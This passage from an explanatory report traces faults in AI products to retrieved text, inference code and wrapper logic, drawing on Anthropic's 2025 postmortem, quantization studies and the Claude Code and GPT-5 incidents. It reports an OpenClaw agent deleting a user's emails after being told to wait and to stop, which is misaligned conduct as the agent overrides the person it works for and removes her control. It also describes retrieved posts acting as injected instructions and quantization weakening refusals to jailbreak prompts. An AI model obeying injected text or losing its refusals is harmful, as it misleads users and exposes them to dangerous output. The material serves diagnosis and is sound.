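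With documents on the same topic, the rate of unsafe answers stayed near or fell below its usual level in three models, rose slightly in Phi-4 and rose clearly in Qwen-2.5. In one case, Qwen refused a dangerous request when it had no documents. Given documents on the topic, it noted that they lacked the answer but supplied one anyway. Given random documents, it also noted that they lacked the answer, but did not supply one. The effect therefore occurs in some models but not all, and both studies used models well behind today's best.

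When a harmless document leads to a dangerous answer, the failure is in post-training. The document only triggers it, as the harmless formatting request did in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. An investigator who turned search off and saw the answer disappear could easily but mistakenly blame retrieval.

### When retrieved text acts as an instruction

Documents and tool results share the context with the model's instructions, so the model can treat a sentence in a web page, an email or a tool's output as an instruction, even though neither the vendor nor the user wrote it. Willison describes a demonstration from February 2025 in which a public post on X changed how Grok 3 answered later questions. The instruction hierarchy is meant to prevent this, but many of the models Laddha and colleagues tested didn't reliably follow it.

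As in Shah's refund case, whoever wrote the text introduced the fault and post-training failed to stop it. To the user, this may look like the effect of a bad system prompt, since the answer departs from the question for no visible reason. But it should happen only when the model retrieves that text.

### How these faults look from outside

Errors from retrieved text tend to change with the day's web content, disappear when search is off, and match a page the answer cites. They can begin when someone publishes a page and end when someone corrects it, without a new release from the vendor. Suzgun and colleagues found that each chatbot drew on a somewhat different mix of sources for the same news, so these errors may affect one chatbot and not another.

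The evidence can disappear quickly. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. An investigator should save the answer, its citations and copies of the cited pages the same day.

Opening the cited page often shows which kind of error occurred. If the mistake is on the page, the model repeated a bad source. If the page is right, the model probably misread it. If the detail isn't on any cited page, the model may have guessed or used a page it didn't cite. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to NPR, only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

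Citations also leave out most of the search. Google says its Overviews may run several related searches in the background, and users don't normally see those queries. Without Grok 4's log, people could have seen that it cited Musk a lot, but not that it had searched for him by name. Citations don't show the results that the product discarded, either. If the search found the right page but the model didn't use it, the answer looks the same as if the search had missed the page.

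Hidden searches can make it hard for an investigator to tell which layer a text came from. When a user got Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, to print what looked like its system prompt, Willison couldn't tell whether the text was Heavy's own prompt or a copy of regular Grok 4's prompt that Heavy had found by searching.

A citation links to the current page, but the model may have received an excerpt from an older stored copy. If the headphone shop's page now gives 14 days and the assistant cites it for 30 days, the customer can't tell whether the model misread the current page or correctly read last month's version. Settling that requires the vendor's record of the exact text that went into the context.

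## Inference code

Two customers can ask the headphone shop's assistant the same question, with the same context and the same weights, and get different answers. Random sampling explains some of this, but the probabilities it samples from also depend on the servers and programs that run the model and the number formats they use.

### How identical weights give different text

A popular model runs on many servers, sometimes with different makes of chip. Routing software sends each request to one server, and the servers may not all have the same settings.

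The messages then pass through the chat template, which adds the markers that separate them. For open models, the template usually comes with the weights, but the serving program applies it, so this report counts mistakes at this step as inference faults. If a marker is missing, the model receives a layout that was not in its training data.

Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on the chip. Engineers write separate kernels for each kind of chip and rewrite them to make them faster. Two correct kernels can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently as a result. A faulty kernel can produce badly wrong probabilities.

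The number format determines how much rounding occurs. Models often run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Some hosts also quantize the weights, rounding them to fewer bits to save memory. Servers group requests from different users into batches, and the batch size can affect the rounding.

Sampling is the last step. Besides the temperature, the inference code usually applies a cutoff that removes unlikely tokens before it picks one. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.99.

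A mistake at this point can change the answer. In the headphones example, the model gave "14" a probability of 0.8 and "30" a probability of 0.2. If a bug drops the most likely token before the draw, only "30" is left, with a probability of 1. Every affected customer then gets the wrong return period, instead of one in five. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help, because the code then picks the most likely of the remaining tokens.

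Rounding can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Suppose "14" has a probability of 0.503 and "30" has 0.497. At temperature zero, the customer should always see "14". If the software keeps only two decimal places, both become 0.50, and the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which token comes first in the vocabulary. A single changed token can also change the rest of the answer, since the model continues from the text already written.

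Sometimes a setting never reaches the server. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes such a bug in Agno, a toolkit for building agents. Its code treated a temperature of 0 as if the developer had set nothing, so Claude used its default of about 1. A developer would have seen only unexpectedly random answers and could easily have blamed the model's host for a mistake in Agno's wrapper.

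### Three bugs at Anthropic

In February 2024 ChatGPT answered some users in gibberish, and OpenAI blamed kernels that gave wrong results on certain chip configurations. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains the best-documented case, in which three bugs overlapped at the company in August and September 2025. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs it on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

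On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a context of a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Suppose 0.8% of requests are misrouted and a programmer sends 50 messages. If each message were routed independently, the programmer would have a 33% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, but most messages would be fine. If all 50 messages stayed on the first server, the chance would be only 0.8%, but when it happened, all 50 would go to the wrong server. Stickiness helps explain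 why some users could see a serious decline while others saw none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

The other two bugs appeared in late August and affected how Claude chose its tokens. On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and an optimization meant to speed up generation began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. This bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

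The last bug was in the selection of likely tokens. Claude's models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but Google's compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for TPUs, converted some steps to 32 bits because the chips handle that format faster. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.503, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses values rounded to 0.50, it drops the top token.

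In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler's approximate version of top-k. A model's vocabulary is spread over many chips, so sorting all the probabilities exactly takes time. The approximate version is faster but can make mistakes among the least likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it dropped the most likely tokens instead.

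This fault was hard to reproduce because it could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed it affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The evidence is weakest for Sonnet 4, where engineers never reproduced the fault and reversed the change only as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and used 32-bit arithmetic for more of the steps, which made the service slightly less efficient.

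The bugs' impact depended heavily on where customers bought Claude. Misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%. The two token bugs didn't affect either platform. A company using Claude through Vertex AI could have seen nothing wrong while programmers using Anthropic's own service were complaining.

### Why the tests missed them

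Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, a month after the misrouting began, but the fix didn't reach every platform until September 18. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics had not shown the decline that users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a stray character may see the error message and correct it, so the final score doesn't change.

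Averages also hide rare faults. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server and those answers are wrong 20 percentage points more often, the overall error rate rises by only 0.16 points. Ordinary variation between test runs could easily hide a change that small. An evaluation would miss misrouting entirely if its requests didn't go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which should help.

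The overlap made diagnosis harder because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers.

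User reports exposed the problem. According to The Decoder, developers were widely sharing examples of Claude's weaker performance by late August. On September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), its running record of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate two bugs, and listed both as resolved. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. By contrast, when users complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out the inference layer.

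Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, criticized Anthropic for apparently lacking unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, and for planning to rely on more evaluations instead. He has a point about the top-k fault, because comparing the approximate selection with an exact one would show whether the top token had survived, without judging Claude's answers. But a fault that changes with the surrounding operations might not appear in an isolated test, so Anthropic probably needed both unit tests and evaluations.

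Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose to save money. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". The pattern of faults fits the denial, since putting Thai characters in English answers would not save money, but outsiders cannot check the denial directly.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Server load can change a model's answer even when everything works as intended. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, an AI company, September 2025) traces the variation that remains at temperature zero to batching, which varies with server load.

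The cause begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from the left, the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

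Thinking Machines argues that the unpredictable finishing times of a chip's parallel processing cores are not the main reason the order varies, although many engineers assumed they were. When it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

The batch size changes with how many other people are using the server, which a user can neither see nor control. With many requests, a kernel can give each long sum to a single core. With few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

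To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. Only the kernels changed, so this is a clean replacement test. The new kernels are slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new kernels.

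Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, and nothing in the experiment suggests that answers get worse when a server is busy. The variation matters more when the most likely next tokens would lead an agent to take different actions. It also matters more when someone is looking for the cause of a fault, because a different answer on a second try may be due only to a change in the server's load.

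### When quantization changes refusals

Rounding the weights themselves has larger effects. In a 4-bit copy of a model, each weight takes one of 16 values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of the original size. People who make such copies often check that the model still writes well, but not that it still refuses harmful requests.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of six small models and various number formats. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, compressed with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format, never changed the refusal rate by more than three points, so the number of bits doesn't determine how much refusals fall.

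Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the cause in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The effects went in opposite directions in two of them. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't better at recognizing harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. The original Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases, and its 4-bit copy did so in 24.2%. The third model didn't clearly change in either test.

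These changes came from the particular pattern of rounding errors in each 4-bit copy, not from disturbing the weights in general. Kaya shuffled the rounding errors and added them back to the original weights. The shuffled errors were just as large, but on average they had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the direction of the effect, while doubling the errors made it larger and halving them made it smaller. Because the pattern differs from one copy to the next, a safety test of the original model, or of someone else's 4-bit copy, doesn't establish how a given copy will behave.

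Quantization changes individual answers much more than it changes the overall rate of harmful output. Kaya's 8-bit copies produced harmful output about as often as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the original word for word, and 3% to 10% of prompts got a different verdict on whether the reply was harmful. A single prompt that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore weak evidence that quantization made the model less safe.

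A host can also compress the model's KV cache without changing the weights. The cache stores intermediate results for each token the model reads, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how often models refused 320 harmful requests when only the cache was compressed to fewer bits.

| Model | Refusals with a 16-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
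| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |

At 4 bits, refusal totals barely changed, but DeepSeek answered 13.3% of the requests it had previously refused. It must also have started refusing other requests, or its total would have fallen further. At 2 bits, refusals dropped sharply in all three models.

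If the original model refuses a request and the compressed version doesn't, the failure originates in the inference code, even though post-training may have left the refusal fragile. These experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their percentages probably don't apply to those models. But the experiments show that a vendor could weaken a model's refusals without retraining it or noticing any loss of quality.

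### One open model on many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host the model and sell access to it, and customers tend to choose among them by price and speed. Moonshot AI found that its Kimi K2 models behaved differently depending on the host. It published a test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, that sends each host the same requests and checks how often the model calls a tool and whether the calls are in the right format.

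In a run on November 15, 2025, K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 on the host Fireworks. All the calls were valid. The difference of 26 between Moonshot's two services gives a rough idea of normal variation, and the gap to Fireworks is about ten times that. Fewer calls aren't necessarily worse, but they mean an agent would sometimes look something up on one host and answer from memory on another.

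An engineer found a much bigger gap when running a K2 model on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the results for about 4,000 requests.

| Where K2 ran | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, before the fixes | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 |

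To find the cause, the engineer built the full prompt outside vLLM and sent it to a simpler interface that doesn't apply the chat template. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the fault was in the template step. vLLM had been leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. For security, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template explicitly declares, and Moonshot's template hadn't declared the option that adds this marker.

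Two smaller faults made the problem worse. vLLM converted empty messages into a data structure that the template printed into the prompt as text. It also discarded usable tool calls whose labels weren't in exactly the expected form, such as a call labeled "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2".

Even after the fixes, 318 calls were invalid, and the engineer noticed the model calling tools that weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can choose when it names a tool (a bug in a similar restriction once affected OpenAI's Codex). So the fault originates in K2's weights, and Moonshot's inference code stops it from reaching customers. Someone who compared only the two services would probably blame vLLM.

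Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many complaints about K2 Thinking's test scores came from people using the wrong sampling settings. The company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service. It also found widespread differences among outside hosts after correcting for such mistakes. Its newer checks include long mathematics problems because faults in quantization or the KV cache can build up over a long answer without being visible in a short one.

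Moonshot also sells access to K2, so it benefits if other hosts look unreliable. But anyone can run the published tests, and the vLLM engineer independently confirmed a serious discrepancy and traced part of it to Moonshot's own template.

### How many faults are silent

A serving fault is silent if the system still returns an answer and reports success. All three of Anthropic's bugs were silent, and so were most of the failed tool calls on vLLM.

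*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count, classifying 705 failures reported by people who were running or fine-tuning open models themselves. The program crashed in 61.1% of cases, froze in 2.7%, and kept running but behaved incorrectly in 33.9%, for example by repeating itself endlessly. Faults in the tokenizer and text handling typically caused incorrect behavior, while crashes mostly came from incompatible software or a lack of memory.

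The true share of silent faults is probably higher than a third, because people report only the faults they notice. Yu and colleagues also searched for reports containing words such as "crash" and "error", and many of the crashes happened during installation, which a vendor's customers never see. All the reports predate late April 2025.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five faults in gateways, the programs that pass requests from an application to several companies' models. Two of the faults were silent. In one, two simultaneous requests in the same conversation overwrote each other's history, so the model answered without some of the earlier messages. In the other, a numbering mistake merged separate tool calls into one unreadable block. By this report's definitions, the lost history is a wrapper fault, though to a user it could look like a weaker model.

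Five cases are too few to estimate how common silent faults are. Users often allege that vendors quietly switch to a quantized or smaller model at busy times. Pandey and Singh wanted to include this too, but they found no case with good enough evidence.

### Telling inference faults from ordinary variation

Inference faults are often intermittent, and they cluster by where the request ran rather than by what the user asked. One host may show a fault while another running the same model doesn't. With sticky routing, one account may get bad responses all afternoon while a colleague's works normally. By contrast, faults tied to a particular string, system prompt or model recur whichever server handles the request.

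Characters from the wrong script are the clearest sign of a fault in the inference code, because a model that is working properly almost never puts a Thai letter in the middle of an English sentence. Broken syntax is also suspicious when the model usually writes clean code. Neither sign is conclusive. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a planted trigger also made a model switch from English to German. That switch happened whenever the trigger appeared, while Anthropic's corrupted answers appeared intermittently across unrelated requests.

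Most faults in this layer are harder to see. If the code picks the second-best token instead of the best, the sentence is usually still fluent and may still be true. If a 4-bit copy of a model refuses less often, the original might still have given the same answers on another run. These faults show up only as a change in rates over many answers, so a user who sees one weak reply can't tell whether it came from a fault or an unlucky draw.

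Investigators are more likely to find the source of a problem if they record the time, account, platform and exact model name with every bad answer. In late August 2025, someone with such records for both Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI could have seen that the stray characters appeared on only one of them. Both were running the same models, so this would have suggested within days that the servers were at fault.

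## Wrapper logic

Even when a model's weights and servers work properly, a product can give poor answers because its wrapper sends the model a poor request. The wrapper makes most of its decisions before the model runs, but it also decides afterwards whether to carry out an action the model requested. Any of these decisions could go wrong when the headphone shop's customer asks about her return.

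| Decision | Possible fault |
| --- | --- |
| Which model answers | A tricky question about an exception goes to a small, cheap model |
| How hard it reasons | At a low setting, the model doesn't check the purchase date |
| How to rewrite the request | "Can I still return these?" becomes "return policy", which loses the word "still" |
| What history to keep | A summary of the chat omits that she bought the headphones three weeks ago |
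| What memory to add | A note about speakers she once bought leads the model to apply the wrong period |
| Which actions need permission | The assistant cancels her order when she only asked a question |

Most of these decisions involve a trade-off. Longer reasoning costs more and takes more time, and a context that keeps everything eventually fills up. Wrapper faults therefore often come from taking a sensible saving too far.

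Two people using the same model may also have different wrappers. In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in ChatGPT. All users were due to get the model, but enhanced personalization went first to two paid plans on the web, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A paying user in the browser could therefore have seen an odd answer that a free user wouldn't get.

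Permission rules are more reliable than instructions. Telling a model to ask before it deletes anything only makes it more likely to ask. A wrapper that holds every delete command until the user presses a button works whatever the model does. Codex also runs commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach.

### The same model in different wrappers

Several 2026 studies kept the model fixed and changed the wrapper. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five wrappers, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and wrapper. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the wrapper added a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. It was the most compliant of the four models in the first wrapper and the least compliant in the second. For one DeepSeek model, the choice of wrapper made no clear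 difference.

Averages can hide how differently a wrapper affects each model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), two common wrapper designs changed safety scores by less than two percentage points on average. A third design, map-reduce, had larger effects, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's score on a sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raising Llama 4's by 18.8.

A small difference in totals can also hide many changed results. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 570 cases in two wrappers, and the results differed on 134. The model succeeded only with the first wrapper in 75 cases and only with the second in 59, so the totals differed by 16. Some of the disagreement must be ordinary variation, which *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues researchers should measure first. On that paper's larger set of tasks, eight of twelve differences between wrappers were within five points.

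Well-built wrappers seem to differ only modestly on average, though the differences are larger for some models. Bugs and badly chosen settings can do more damage.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had three causes, each with its own dates and symptoms.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
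| Deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Code quality fell |

In February, Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort by default, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic found that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so it made medium the default. It announced the change in a dialog in the product and later added a startup notice, but most users stayed on medium. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on Hacker News that users could restore high effort with a command. One programmer replied that they had lost about a day of work to the drop in quality before learning of the new default.

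The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers cache recent input, but they drop the cached copy after an hour without activity and have to process the whole history again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Cherny's extreme example, a 900,000-token session in which that one message could use up a significant part of a user's allowance.

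Anthropic decided to shorten that first message by removing all but the latest block of reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to do this once and then keep new reasoning as usual, but a bug made it do this on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose each turn produces one block of reasoning, and a programmer takes a long lunch after turn 10. At turn 15 the model should have five blocks, from turns 10 to 14, but it has only the block from turn 14.

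The model could still see its edits and tool calls, but not the reasons for them. For example, an agent that had left a file alone because another program needed it might later change the file. Removing the reasoning also stopped new requests from matching the cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug. One changed how the servers queued messages and ran only inside the company, so employees were using a slightly different system from customers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the public version seemed fine too. Anthropic doesn't explain how either experiment interfered with the bug.

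The bug also appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which an ordinary test wouldn't include. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. When Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was to the system prompt, so by this report's definitions it wasn't a wrapper fault. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's tendency to write a lot makes it smarter on hard problems. A coding agent often uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what to do next, so the 25-word limit probably removed some useful work. The 3% drop on one evaluation appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic says the limit did harm in combination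 with other prompt changes.

Only the first two changes overlapped in time, and they affected different people. Someone who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. The complaints looked to Anthropic like a broad and inconsistent decline, and in early March they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

Users' records helped but could mislead. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Replying to an analysis that found a 67% drop in reasoning by late February, Cherny warned that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning. The stored transcripts no longer contained it, although the model was still reasoning. Cherny also said that Opus 4.6 had been setting its own reasoning length since February 9. None of the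 three changes in the postmortem could have caused a drop in February, because the first came in March.

The API was unaffected because the faults were in what Claude Code sent to it. The effort level is a value in each request, an optional header controls whether reasoning is deleted, and the length limits were part of Claude Code's system prompt. Programmers who call the API directly choose all of these themselves. But the faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. An investigator who tested another company's agent built with that toolkit could have seen the same decline and wrongly blamed the model.

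### The broken router at GPT-5's launch

In Claude Code, users at least knew which model they had chosen. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's system card describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. Its choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reaches the usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over.

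The router failed almost immediately. On August 8 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that it had been down for part of the previous day and that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Altman didn't say which model had answered in the meantime, but most likely the fast model handled questions that needed the reasoning model. OpenAI adjusted how the router chose between models and promised to make it clearer which one was answering.

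The router failure can't explain every complaint about GPT-5. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quotes William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, who thought the new model wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4. The computer scientist Jiaxuan You suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined their answers, but couldn't confirm it. In ChatGPT, a weak model and a bad routing decision can produce the same weak answer. Developers could tell the two causes apart by calling the reasoning model directly through the API.

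OpenAI later stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and Go subscribers to a stronger model. A December 2025 update made GPT-5.2 Instant their default and ended the switching, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

Routing can change the model even when the user has picked one. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Codex user describes the agent becoming slower and feeling different one afternoon. The user turned on Codex's logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model in the response. The likely reason is a cybersecurity check. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as saying that it rerouted some users because of such checks and planned to add notifications. In the app, this safety measure could therefore look like a worse model, while developers who triggered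 the checks through the API would get an error message.

Claude Code also passes some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and InfoQ reports that users can see this only in detailed logs.

### The agent that forgot to ask

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run on the user's own computer. The agent started deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. According to her explanation, which Willison reproduces, the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

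Many wrappers use compaction to keep a session within the model's context limit. When a session nears the limit, the wrapper has a model summarize it, discards the original text and continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but her screenshot shows a plan to trash only emails from before February 15 that weren't on a list to keep.

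Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting emails after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The wrapper may have held her messages until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have ignored them.

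Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 afterwards. Compaction wasn't the only difference, because the researchers also sent a message such as "continue" after it. All 100 sessions received such a message, so comparing them with each other gives better evidence. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%).

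When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In those 13, the model disobeyed an instruction the user had just given. The wrapper introduced the fault by losing the instruction, but post-training had also not made the model follow it reliably. A wrapper that required the user to approve each deletion would have prevented the damage in every session.

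### What summaries leave out

Across their main tests, Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of such instructions survived compaction. That figure is probably too low for leading products, because the tests used mostly open models and inserted each instruction into a long history about other things. Real coding sessions are most likely a fairer guide, and in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 of them and found that 81% of the users' requirements survived.

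Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can often recover the goal and its progress from the files it has written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

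Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each new summary starts from the last one. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

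Salle and colleagues also tested a wrapper that deletes the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing. GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 was unaffected, so a wrapper change that is safe for one model can harm another. The Opus 4.6 result is consistent with the Claude Code complaints, because Anthropic's bug deleted the model's reasoning on every turn, not just before a summary.

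Wang and colleagues propose having a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instructions to a separate list, and attach the list to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions.

### Gemini's images of people

A wrapper can also change the user's words before the model receives them. Many people suspected this in February 2024, when Google's Gemini app produced historically inaccurate images. The Washington Post (2024) reported that a widely shared post showed Gemini answering a request for a portrait of an American Founding Father with pictures of a Native American man, a Black man and an Asian man. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

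In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Raghavan named two causes of the feature's errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan didn't say what the tuning consisted of. It could have been further training of the image model, Imagen 2, or instructions and code in the app.

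Outsiders mostly suspected the app. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell told the Post that Google might be adding terms to users' requests, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". She also suggested that the app might be generating extra images and giving priority to those of people with darker skin. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2022, when it said it made its image generator's results more diverse with a change "applied at the system level". Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* treated prompt rewriting as the explanation. Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* was more careful, calling the images strong hints but not proof.

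Prompt rewriting would explain the images well, because code that adds an ethnicity to a request without considering its historical setting would treat a chef and a Founding Father alike. A Post reporter's requests, including one for "a handsome man", produced white people, which is also consistent with rewriting if the app chose the added terms at random. But an image model trained to show a range of people could make the same mistakes, and Google's explanation is compatible with either cause. Sending identical requests to the app and directly to Imagen 2 would have helped distinguish the two. If the app alone had produced the wrong images, the cause would probably have been in its code or instructions.

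### How wrapper faults look from outside

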